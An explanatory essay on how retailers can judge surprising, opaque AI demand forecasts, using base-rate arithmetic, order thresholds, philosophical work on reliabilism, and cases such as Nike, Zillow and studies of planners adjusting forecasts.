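# Checking surprising AI forecasts against human reasoning: stock orders, medicine and military decisions

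## Why is a surprising stock order hard to judge?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will buy in a coming period. Shops, wholesalers and manufacturers use it to decide how much to buy or make, and many now leave the estimate to machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of these forecasts are opaque, meaning that users cannot find out what produced a particular forecast. Some are surprising, meaning that they predict something users thought unlikely given what they already knew. When a forecast is both, the natural response is to cross-check it against reasons or evidence that people can assess for themselves. Hospitals and armed forces face the same difficulty with advice about patients and targets, but it is easiest to see in a shop, where the stakes are financial.

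A hypothetical chain sells about 1,000 units of a product a month, and its AI system forecasts 5,000 for next month. Nobody at the chain expected such a jump, and nobody can find out where the number came from. Each unit costs the chain $6 and sells for $10, and the chain clears leftovers at $2. An extra unit therefore earns $4 if it sells at full price and loses $4 if it doesn't. Ordering the extra 4,000 units would earn the chain $16,000 if demand reaches 5,000 and lose it $16,000 if demand stays at 1,000. The chain would break even on the extra units if demand is 3,000.

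### From forecast to order

Demand forecasts rely mainly on sales history. Amazon says its earlier forecasting systems worked from sales history, and its newer model adds data such as weather patterns and holiday schedules. Amazon forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day, so a person can look at only a tiny fraction of the forecasts.

A demand estimate is not yet an order. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, list what else a purchase quantity depends on: lead times, stock in hand, expiry dates, service policies, capacity. An order rule combines these with the forecast. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting methods for products that sell irregularly, uses a common one, the order-up-to rule. At each review the firm orders whatever brings its stock up to a target level S. In the standard form,

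S = (expected demand over L + R) + z × σ

Here L is the lead time, R is the time between reviews, and σ measures how much demand varies over the two combined. The safety factor z depends on how sure the firm wants to be of not running out. To cover demand with probability τ, the firm sets z = Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the example, a missing unit and a surplus unit both cost $4. A chain that cares only about this month's money would therefore aim for an even chance of covering demand, which makes τ one half and z zero. The safety stock is then zero, so the target equals the forecast of 5,000 units. If the order has to cover one month and the chain has 200 units in the back room, the rule gives an order of 4,800 units, where a month ago it would have given 800. The buyer should redo this arithmetic on paper, but it doesn't explain why the forecast is 5,000.

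Approval comes last. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built with a large supermarket chain, in which software agents running on language models forecast demand and draft purchase orders. A manager has to approve an order before it goes to the supplier. The person who approves it also takes the blame. According to *Opening the "Black Box"* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2023), managers who find a shortage or a late delivery are unlikely to accept the excuse that an AI system made the decision.

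### The buyer's dilemma

The system may have found a pattern that people missed. Katrandjian (2011) reports in the ABC News story *Hurricane Irene* that Walmart had learned from past hurricanes that strawberry Pop-Tarts are among the most purchased foods, especially after storms. Few buyers would have guessed this, though it is easy to explain afterwards, since Pop-Tarts need no cooking when the power is out. The system could also be right because past sales understate demand. As Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out, recorded sales measure transactions, which can fall short of what customers wanted when the shelf is empty. If the product has been selling out in the first week of every month, demand was above 1,000 all along.

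The forecast may instead result from a data error. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want the software to check for duplicate records, missing feeds, reversed transactions and wrong unit conversions before it makes a forecast. A conversion error alone could produce the number in the example. If the product comes in packs of five and the sales feed has started counting single pieces, 1,000 packs would be recorded as 5,000 units.

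Errors in retail stock records are common, but the typical error is too small to explain this order. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, an analysis of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer, found 65% of them wrong. ECR Retail Loss' *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%* found errors for about the same share of products in 11 stores of a large British grocer. The median error there was four units when the record was too high and three when it was too low. These findings are a reason to distrust stock records in general, but turning an order for 800 into one for 4,800 would take a much bigger fault, and presumably a much rarer one.

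The buyer sees the same figure of 5,000 whether the forecast is right or wrong. If she approves only the forecasts that match her expectations, she places roughly the orders she would have placed without the system. If she approves every forecast, the chain could drop her review without changing any orders. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the same problem for a person who gets an AI system's advice on whether a maze has a way through. Unless they solve the maze themselves, they can only trust the answer blindly or ignore it, and neither policy makes the pair more accurate than the better of the two alone.

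She needs a reason to approve one surprising forecast and refuse another. The system's track record might give her one, by showing how likely a forecast like this is to come true. An explanation of where the 5,000 came from might also give her one, but she has no explanation, and it matters a good deal why.

### Why nobody can say where the number came from

Jenna Burrell's paper on how machine-learning algorithms "think", summarized in Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019), identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where the vendor knows or could find out which inputs raised the forecast but treats the model as proprietary. The second is lack of skill, where the information exists but the buyer cannot read code or statistical output. The third is complexity, where the model is too large and tangled for anyone to follow, including its makers.

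These causes look alike to the buyer, but they call for different responses. A contract can deal with secrecy, and a colleague with the right training can make up for the buyer's lack of it. Neither helps much with complexity. Supply Chain Management Review notes that planning systems often base a decision on thousands of variables, with nonlinear relationships and many layers of calculation. An engineer with full access can print out every step and still be unable to tell the buyer anything she can use. Before a chain concludes that nobody can explain a forecast, it makes sense to have someone outside the purchasing department try.

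### A reason for the prediction, or a description of the model

"Why 5,000?" can be a question about the world, where a good answer might be that a rival shop is closing, or about the software, where the answer describes how the model turned its inputs into that output. People very easily switch from one question to the other.

*AI Makes Decisions We Don’t Understand. That’s a Problem* (Xu, 2021) quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, on how a model arrives at its answer: "There is no specific answer besides the weights of the model." The weights are the numbers that the system adjusted as it learned. Lipton thinks it is fair to ask how a machine reached its answer, but not why. His answer about the weights is correct, but it doesn't help a buyer judge a surprising order.

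Developers can provide a feature attribution, which is easier to understand than raw weights. It assigns each input a share of the prediction. For example, it might attribute 2,900 of the extra 4,000 units to recent sales in the northern stores. This still only describes the model, and doesn't show whether those sales were real or will continue.

If the reason given is that a rival is closing, the buyer can check by telephoning the shop or walking past it. It is more useful to ask how much the shop used to sell. If it sold about 4,000 units a month and its customers have nowhere else to go, an order of 5,000 is about right. If it sold 600, the closure justifies ordering somewhat more, but not five times as much. A reason in this sense gives her something to test, including whether the order is the right size.

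Amazon had forecast errors whose explanation lay entirely outside its forecasting system. Its forecasting director told Inside Retail (2025) that the company kept seeing errors for clear backpacks across the United States. The forecasts were too low because people going to Taylor Swift's Eras Tour were buying bags that the stadiums would admit. Studying the system's weights was unlikely to reveal the tour, because the system had not accounted for it, so a list of concert dates would have been more useful.

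Descriptions of a model can help people spot errors. Rayid Ghani, also at Carnegie Mellon, gave Xu the example of a hypothetical medical model that relies heavily on the day of the week on which patients enter hospital. Anyone who learned that would be suspicious. Likewise, if the whole jump to 5,000 comes from one store's feed, which doubled overnight and then doubled again, the buyer has good grounds to hold the order. Fok and Weld argue that a list of influential inputs can occasionally expose a fatal flaw, but it rarely lets a person confirm that the answer is right, since a model can go wrong on sensible inputs.

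Case Western Reserve University's *Forecasting with Clarity* is more hopeful. It says a black-box demand forecast doesn't show managers whether price, season, region, stock limits or promotions explain the number, and it describes a student project that rebuilt a manufacturer's forecasts with models people can read. Managers could then see which of these factors were "most responsible for projected changes". This is plausible and probably helpful, though the article gives no figures for accuracy or profit. It also infers causes from the model, which Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn against. If a planner runs a forecast with and without a promotion, the difference shows how the promotion changes the model's forecast, but it does not establish what the promotion causes customers to do.

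The prototype that Bandara and colleagues built writes a justification for the choice of supplier with every purchase order, and a rationale for the allocation with every replenishment plan. A fluent explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, this matters less than whether a person can check the explanation. That seems right for a single order. If the text mentions that a rival is closing, and the rival is in fact closing, the buyer has learned something useful even if the model's number came from something else. But this fact about the rival gives her little reason to believe next month's surprising number. Whether explanations make people any better at telling good forecasts from bad ones is a question for experiments.

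### Why a forecast is not like a label

Some AI output needs no explanation because a person can check it directly. If a program labels a photograph of a cat "dog", anyone can see the mistake. Ghani distinguishes tasks that people do well but slowly, such as labelling pictures, from tasks that they do badly at any speed, such as predicting who will be unemployed for a long time. AI saves time on the first kind, but people want it for the second because they cannot produce the answer themselves, so they have nothing to check the output against. According to Ghani, explanations don't solve this problem, because people who understood the matter well enough to judge an explanation would not have needed the computer.

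The buyer can compare the forecast with actual sales after a month, but that is too late to help with the order. Even then, one month's sales of one product are weak evidence of whether the forecast was sensible. Customers' behaviour is partly chance, so sales can match a silly forecast or miss a sensible one. Fok and Weld raise a similar problem in medicine when they ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome happened to be unlucky.

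Her decision also affects what she can learn about demand, whereas the photograph shows a cat whatever anyone decides. If she orders 5,000 and sells 1,000, she knows that the forecast was wrong. If she rejects the forecast, stocks 1,000 and sells them all, her records show the 1,000 sales she expected, though demand might have been 1,100 or 5,000. The date she sold out would give her a clue, if someone recorded it. A cautious buyer can therefore reject good forecasts for years while her sales figures seem to confirm each decision.

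### Opacity where mistakes are expensive

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses the words it does when it summarises a financial document, or why it sometimes errs. Such systems are "grown more than they are built", he wrote, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. He argued that this opacity keeps them out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set limits on their behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage assessment, he added, the obstacle is that the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic's aim was for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

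Amodei acknowledges that he has an interest here, because his company hopes that being able to explain decisions will give it a commercial edge. He is also writing about generative models, not demand forecasters, which retailers do use, opaque or not, on hundreds of millions of products a day. The difference probably lies in the limits he mentions. If the 5,000 is wrong, the chain can lose at most $16,000 on 4,000 unsold units, and the buyer can work that out before she orders, without understanding anything about the model.

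## Can a good track record settle whether to trust the forecast?

A wrong order for 5,000 units would cost the chain at most $16,000, but the buyer still doesn't know how likely the order is to be wrong. If she asks the vendor, she will probably hear about the system's track record, meaning how often its past forecasts of a given kind proved right. Suppose the record is excellent. One can still argue that it doesn't help her:

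1. A company should rely on a surprising forecast only if it has grounds for thinking that the forecast will probably come true.
2. Those grounds have to be either reasons that people can assess or the system's track record.
3. A system's overall track record reveals little about its surprising forecasts.
4. An opaque forecast comes without reasons.
5. So the company cannot judge whether an opaque and surprising forecast deserves trust.

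The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute at least one of them. Some arithmetic shows that the premise about overall track records is correct, though it may look the easiest to dispute because a system that is nearly always right seems to deserve some trust when it forecasts something odd.

### What 97.9% accuracy leaves out

Suppose a system forecasts surges, which are months when demand for a product jumps to about five times its usual level. A forecast of a surge is called an alarm. Surges occur in 1% of product-months (one product for one month), and this is the base rate, or how often the predicted event happens. The system catches 90% of surges. Its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary months in which it wrongly forecasts a surge, is 2%. This example is invented, but its figures describe a rather good system.

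Over 10,000 product-months the results look like this:

| | System forecasts a surge | System forecasts ordinary sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary month | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The system is right in 9,792 cases out of 10,000, or 97.9%. But it raises 288 alarms, and only 90 of them are true, so the chance that a given alarm is true is 31%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

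P(surge | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.009 / 0.0288 ≈ 31%

Almost all of the system's 97.9% accuracy comes from correctly forecasting ordinary months, when nobody needed much help. A program that forecast ordinary sales for every product every month would be right 99% of the time, making it more accurate overall than the system, but it would miss every surge.

The alarm is still strong evidence. The system is 45 times as likely to raise one in a surge month as in an ordinary month (90% against 2%), so an alarm increases the probability of a surge from 1% to 31%. A surge remains less likely than not because it was so unlikely to begin with.

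If the buyer can get only one number from the vendor, she should ask for the false-alarm rate. If the system caught every surge but kept its 2% false-alarm rate, only 34% of its alarms would be true. If the vendor instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, 65% of the alarms would be true, although overall accuracy would rise only from 97.9% to 99.4%. The base rate matters just as much. If a hurricane is approaching and surges occur in 10% of product-months like this one, the original system's alarm is right 83% of the time.

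### How sure does the buyer have to be?

Whether 31% is enough depends on what the chain can gain or lose. Let p be the probability of a surge, G the gain from the extra order if the surge comes, and L the loss if it doesn't. The expected result of ordering the extra units is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting on a forecast has a better expected result than not acting. In the example, L and G are both $16,000, so the threshold is 50%. Since 31% is below the threshold, the chain should not order on the alarm alone. If it ordered after all 288 alarms, and prices were the same for every product, it would gain $16,000 on 90 orders and lose $16,000 on the other 198, an average loss of $6,000 per alarm.

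The threshold depends on the prices, not on the software. If the supplier agreed to take back unsold units at $5, the chain would lose $1 on each surplus unit instead of $4. L would fall to $4,000 and the threshold to 20%, so the buyer should order the extra units on the alarm alone. If leftovers were worthless, L would be $24,000 and the threshold 60%.

So the argument's opening premise is too strict. With generous returns, a company can sensibly act on a forecast that will probably turn out wrong. The buyer needs grounds for thinking that the forecast's probability of being right is above the threshold, which might be lower or higher than 50%.

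This calculation allows only two levels of demand, 1,000 and 5,000, and assumes that the chain cares only about its average result. The second assumption is reasonable for a large chain making hundreds of such decisions, but a small shop that one bad order could bankrupt should require more than 50%.

### What a checkable reason is worth

Now suppose the buyer has a reason she can check, such as a claim that a rival shop is closing, and she phones the shop. Suppose also that such reasons hold up in 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. Then 72 of the 90 true alarms pass the check, along with about 20 of the 198 false ones. An alarm that passes is therefore true 78% of the time, compared with 9% for an alarm that fails, so the buyer should order only if the alarm passes.

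The value of the check is the difference it makes to the chain's expected result. Without it the buyer orders nothing extra and gains nothing. With it, she orders on the alarms that pass, and the average over all alarms is

(0.3125 × 0.80 − 0.6875 × 0.10) × $16,000 = $2,900

Here 0.3125 is the unrounded chance that an alarm is true. The chain should be willing to pay up to $2,900 per alarm for this check, enough for many telephone calls.

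A reason is no evidence for a forecast if it would persuade her just as often when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the software attaches a fluent rationale to every alarm, and she finds 95% of the rationales persuasive whether or not the surge is coming. After she reads one, the probability of a surge is still 31%. If she places an order whenever she is persuaded, the chain loses an average of $5,700 per alarm, whereas it would lose nothing if she ignored the alarms.

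A reason can be informative without changing the decision. If a reason held up in 80% of true alarms and 40% of false ones, finding that it held up would raise the probability to 48%. That is still below the threshold, so she would decline whether or not it held up. In this example, a reason has to hold up at least 2.2 times as often in true alarms as in false ones to change the order.

The 80% and the 10% need a basis too, which makes it hard to separate reasons from track records as the premise does. The buyer believes that a rival's closure matters because she, or someone she trusts, has seen what happens to sales when a competitor shuts. Her confidence in that reason therefore rests on an informal track record. The premise that an opaque forecast comes without reasons also needs qualifying. The system supplies none, but the buyer can look for her own in concert dates, weather reports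 and the shop across the road.

### When a surprise counts against the system

The buyer may not even know whether the system is working properly today. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this doubt for a scientist whose instrument may be faulty. In their heavily simplified model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one is a randomiser that gives a positive report with some fixed probability a, whatever the facts are.

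Let r be the buyer's prior confidence that the system works and h the base rate of surges. When the system reports a surge, her confidence that it works should become

P(working | surge report) = (r × h) / (r × h + (1 − r) × a)

Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the system works, and thinks that a working system would report a surge 1% of the time and a broken one 20% of the time. One surprising report would then cut her confidence to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.020), or 31%, because a broken system is 20 times as likely to report a surge. An unsurprising report would raise her confidence only to 92%.

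This 31% is the probability that the system works, and it matches the earlier 31% only by coincidence. The probability of the surge in this model is 32%. Both calculations give a probability well below the 50% she needs.

A buyer who responds to a strange forecast by doubting the software is reasoning correctly if the broken system behaves like this. If the system also reports a surge in an unrelated product on the same day, her confidence that it works should fall further, to 2%, and the probability of the original surge to 3%. Bovens and Hartmann derive a related result for experiments. Under some conditions, a second positive report from the same instrument on a different test lowers confidence in the hypothesis that both tests support, because it makes a faulty instrument the more likely explanation.

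A second system that draws on separate data would help a great deal. If she trusts it equally and it also reports a surge in the first product, the probability of that surge rises from 32% to 96%. Getting the same forecast from a second run of the first system would raise it to only 70% in the model, which assumes that a broken system gives a new random answer each time. Real forecasting software that reads the same faulty sales feed twice will most likely repeat its mistake, so the second run may add nothing.

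The result also depends heavily on how the system fails. If a broken system reported surges only 1% of the time, as often as they actually happen, a surge report would leave her confidence at 90%. The unit-conversion error described earlier, which turns packs of five into single pieces, is neither random nor rare among the products it affects. She would therefore do better to learn which faults the software has had before than to rely on a general estimate of 20%.

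### Trusting what nobody can explain

People rely on many things they can't explain. Most patients don't know how their medicines work, and most cooks couldn't explain an oven thermometer. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a person's belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person doesn't understand the process. If this is right, the buyer may not need a reason for the 5,000.

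Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the view to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A large simulation runs through more steps than any person could inspect, so if justification required inspecting them, nobody would be justified in believing the results. They argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good next cup more likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

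Durán and Formanek don't let the user off entirely. A researcher who claims that a simulation is reliable has to be able to defend the methods that established this. So people still need reasons, but the reasons concern the process and not the individual result. They list four sources:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
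- robustness analysis, which means checking whether different models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

Two simulations of an influenza epidemic illustrate robustness. One followed individual people in Italy, and the other followed whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher. Researchers could then be fairly confident about the timing without tracing every step of either program. Such agreement is a third ground for trust, alongside reasons for the particular forecast and a track record of past ones, so the premise that allows only those two is too narrow.

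The more damaging reply to the argument is that track records can still be the main source of trust if the chain keeps a better one. Overall accuracy reveals little about alarms, but the chain could keep a separate record of them. With 10,000 products, it would get about 288 alarms a month and find at the end of the month that about 90 had come true. From that sample, it could conclude that the true share is probably between 26% and 37%, safely below 50%. But the alarms in one month are not fully independent, since a single storm or bad feed can set off dozens. The chain should therefore collect several months of alarms before relying on so narrow a range.

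The chain can check the forecasts by recording when products sell out, without ordering 5,000 units of everything. If demand for a product really is 5,000 a month, an ordinary stock of 1,000 will sell out in about six days.

The number of alarms can also indicate whether the software is working. In the model of a broken system, the chain would get about 2,000 alarms in a month instead of 288. The head office can check that total, while a buyer who sees only one forecast has to guess.

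So the chain can judge the forecast without knowing the reasons for it. The judgement is unfavourable, because an alarm that comes true 31% of the time doesn't justify the order, but it still answers the question that, according to the argument, nobody could answer. More records might lead to a favourable judgement. Suppose that 100 of the 288 alarms concern seasonal goods and 60 of those come true, while only 30 of the remaining 188 do. The chain should then order on alarms for seasonal goods, which are true 60% of the time, and ignore the rest, which are true 16% of the time.

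Durán has since argued, in *Beyond transparency* (2025), that reliability depends on how a system tends to perform across the range of cases it may encounter, and is "not merely a matter of track record". He compares such a system to a microscope, which scientists trust partly because the laws of optics explain why it should work and partly because trained people can accept or reject what it shows.

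Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and Durán puts the network's accuracy at roughly 95%. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random, accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the network's output still doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to these. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings.

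The classifier's flags would also be less reliable in places where criminals are rarer. About 40% of the people in the photographs were criminals by the study's definition. In a town where the figure was 1%, a classifier that correctly identified 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else would be wrong about five out of every six people it flagged as criminals.

Demand forecasts are in a better position. The chain tests an alarm against what customers buy, which is what it wants to know, in the same shops where it will use the next alarm. Durán's point about manufactured accuracy still applies, because a vendor can adjust a model until it closely fits last year's sales. The chain should therefore count only forecasts that the system made before the month began.

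### Where the record runs out

A chain with 10,000 products can learn from its alarms in a few months. A shop with 100 products gets about three alarms a month and would need more than eight years to collect 288. A single product triggers an alarm about once in three years. If three of the first ten alarms were true, the real share of true alarms could easily be anywhere from 7% to 65%, a range that includes the threshold.

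Large organisations also run short of past cases when they count only those that closely resemble the one at hand. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, discusses what users should do when an opaque system contradicts their own judgement, which he calls the reconciliation problem. A reliabilist would tell them to defer to whichever is more reliable. Hatherley, whose examples are mainly medical, replies that the comparison can come out differently for the whole population, the local community and people with one particular condition, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these levels. Similarly, a shop could judge an alarm for sunscreen by the record of all alarms (31% true), of alarms for seasonal goods (60% true) or of alarms for sunscreen in May. The last record is the most relevant, but it may contain only two alarms.

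I don't think this difficulty defeats the reliabilist in retail, where results arrive every month and a chain can test which groupings predict best. But it is serious when outcomes take years to appear or each case is unusual.

Records also go out of date. Machine-learning systems get worse when the data they receive stops resembling the data they learned from, which researchers call dataset shift. Developers respond by retraining the model, but Hatherley points out that even small updates can change its behaviour a lot, and that the newest version isn't necessarily right where it disagrees with the old one. After an update, the chain's 288 alarms from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on how similarly the two versions behave on surges. A vendor's announcement that average accuracy has improved doesn't show how similar they are in those cases.

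Some forecasts concern conditions that nobody has recorded before, a problem astronomers have had to consider carefully. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, but its measurements are so sparse that many very different images would fit them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask when astronomers could trust an opaque machine-learning method to fill in the gaps. They require varied training data and a continuing check for bias. For sources already imaged at the same resolution, they also require tests against established results. If the method passes, they see little need to explain it. For anything new, they require agreement with independent methods.

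Doboszewski and Elder give the example of PRIMO, an imaging method that learned from about 30,000 snapshots of simulated black holes. It produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. Some of the added detail is finer than the telescopes can resolve, so no other method can currently confirm it, and they conclude that findings based on that detail shouldn't be treated as reliable. Agreement with earlier images wouldn't add much support either, because PRIMO relies partly on results from those images.

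They also describe a cosmology model that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. It failed when researchers tried it on galaxies from a different family of simulations. Durán and Formanek likewise warn that a method with a good history can become unreliable when it is moved to a completely different domain.

For surprising forecasts, Doboszewski and Elder recommend comparing the opaque method with others to check that the method itself didn't produce the surprise. The buyer's arithmetic is consistent with this, since a second independent system supported the predicted surge far more than a second look at the first system did. Part of the original argument still holds. An organisation can't judge an opaque forecast from the system's record if the record contains too few such forecasts, if the situation is unlike those in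 the record, or if nobody has recorded how the forecasts turned out. The buyer would be in this position if she opened a shop in a new country, or during a pandemic. She would then need independent evidence about the world, and the size of the possible loss would matter more than anything the vendor could show her about last year.

### The broken leg

Even a good record on the right kind of forecast doesn't mean that the system's forecast should always override human judgment. Psychologists have argued about this since long before machine learning. Grove and Meehl contrast formal prediction, which uses an equation or a table to reach a probability, with informal prediction "in the head" of an expert. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout defend the general rule that, given the same evidence, statistical formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably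 as human experts, and usually more reliably. One formula for the auction price of mature Bordeaux wines accounted for 83% of the variation and did better than expert tasters.

The words "given the same evidence" matter a lot here. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* describes an example the psychologist imagined, in which a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema. A clinician knows that the man has recently broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. She should predict that he won't go, even if she is generally a much worse predictor than the formula, because she has private information, meaning something relevant that she knows and the system was not given.

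A broken leg has three features that most doubts about a forecast lack. The clinician can be certain of it, it has an obvious and large effect on whether the man goes out, and it is rare enough that the formula's good record was probably built up on people without one. A buyer has similar evidence if she learned this morning that the manufacturer has recalled the product. She should cancel the order even if the forecast of 5,000 was sensible yesterday. If she merely feels that 5,000 is too many, her feeling probably reflects the same sales history that the system has already used, and acting on it would count that history twice.

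The same rule can favour a larger order. If she knows that a big rival is about to close and the system has no data on competitors, her information could raise a 31% alarm above the threshold. But if the system had already picked up the closure from local news, the 31% would partly reflect it, and she would risk counting it twice.

Managers often use their knowledge in a cruder way, as a limit on what the software may do. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study such limits mathematically. Their example is a petrol station whose software recommends a price of $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager refuses to go above $5.00. The final decision is the lower of the two numbers:

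final decision = min(algorithm's decision, human limit)

They show that the limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm's decisions approach the best possible ones as data accumulates and the human rule doesn't improve. They also identify three situations in which it can help: the algorithm lacks information such as what competitors are doing, its model has the wrong form, or its data contains errors. A unit-conversion fault is a data error, and a cap of 2,000 units would have limited the damage even if no one had found the fault. But a cap applies to true surges as well as false ones, so the chain would order too little whenever customers really do want 5,000 units. Knowing about a recall doesn't create this problem, because that knowledge is specific to this product in this month.

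To tell whether she has private information, the buyer needs to know what data the system received and when. This is much easier to find out than why it forecast 5,000, because a vendor who can't explain any of the forecasts can still list the inputs. If the inputs don't include recalls, or were last updated before this morning's notice, she has information that the system lacks.

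## What happens when people follow or override automated stock orders?

An override is a human decision to change or reject what a system recommends. Few overrides rest on information as solid as a recall notice or a broken leg. You can't tell from one order whether the person who changed it had information or only a feeling, but you might be able to tell from thousands. Several retailers have compared what happens when staff have the last word with what happens when they don't. Those comparisons are better evidence than any single disaster, but we start with two disasters because each company blamed its forecasting.

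### Nike's shoes and Zillow's houses

In the summer of 2000, Nike began planning production with new software from i2 Technologies, which forecast demand for its shoes. The following February, Nike told investors that problems with the software had reduced the quarter's shoe sales by $80 million to $100 million. Nike's shares fell 19% and i2's fell 22%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001). Nike's profit for the quarter was $97 million, at least $48 million below forecast according to the technology magazine Baseline. Nike's chairman, Philip Knight, blamed weak footwear revenue in the United States and trouble with the new planning systems, which left Nike with too many of some shoes and too few of others, in a statement quoted in E-Commerce Times' *i2 Falls on Reported Link to Nike Woes*.

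Most of the problems Nike described had little to do with how the software made its forecasts. Staff placed some orders twice, once in the old system and once in the new one, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* reports Nike's later view that the software was slow, had bugs and didn't integrate well, and that planners had too little training before it went live. Staff also had to download the demand forecasts and reload them into the supply planner by hand, sometimes every week. i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software.

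A planner could have caught the duplicate orders by comparing the two order books, without knowing how the forecasting method worked. The forecasts themselves were harder to check. CIO argues that if Nike made a strategic mistake, it was trusting software that was supposed to predict demand from past sales. Nike did later move its short- and medium-range planning to another supplier's system. The case is weak evidence about opacity because it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from poor forecasts and how much from doubled orders.

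Zillow, an American property company, bought houses directly from their owners and resold them. To make money, it had to forecast each house's resale price. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), and it had paid too much. It reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter (Zillow, 2021). The division that bought the houses lost $422 million in the third quarter (Inman, 2021). Zillow closed the programme and cut a quarter of its workforce.

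Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Nobody could check most of the newest forecasts in time, because a house's resale price is known only when it sells, and Zillow was buying three houses for every one it sold. Older results had also become a poor guide. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021), the housing economist Ali Wolf says that "COVID broke our models". The model's opacity seems to have mattered less than these problems, since an analyst who understood every step still wouldn't have known what people would pay for houses in a pandemic.

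Zillow had other problems too. It had paused purchases in October because it lacked the capacity to handle them, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that the business would make steady profits only at a scale that needed too much capital. Forecasting errors were also worse for Zillow than for a shop, because house prices tend to rise and fall together, so a mistaken view of the market affects every purchase. A shop that is wrong about one product is often right about others in the same month.

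Neither case shows whether closer human review would have helped, because there is no second Nike or Zillow that reviewed its forecasts differently.

### Sixty thousand forecasts at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners adjusted the software's figures by hand, and compared both the original and the adjusted forecasts with actual sales. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) had already described the same companies for a business audience in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at the food manufacturer. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month.

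In three of the companies the changes helped a little, reducing the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a planner who makes a large change, such as halving a forecast, may have to defend it to senior managers, so she is likely to do it only when she has a good reason. She may make a 2% change just to show that she has looked at the forecast.

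Changes that lowered the forecast did much better than changes that raised it, and more than a third of the upward changes at these three companies moved the forecast the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which planners tend to pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward changes.

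Later data mostly show the same pattern. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners who adjusted machine-learning forecasts for a large European grocer. Across 30 million forecasts, their adjustments did not improve accuracy on average, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*.

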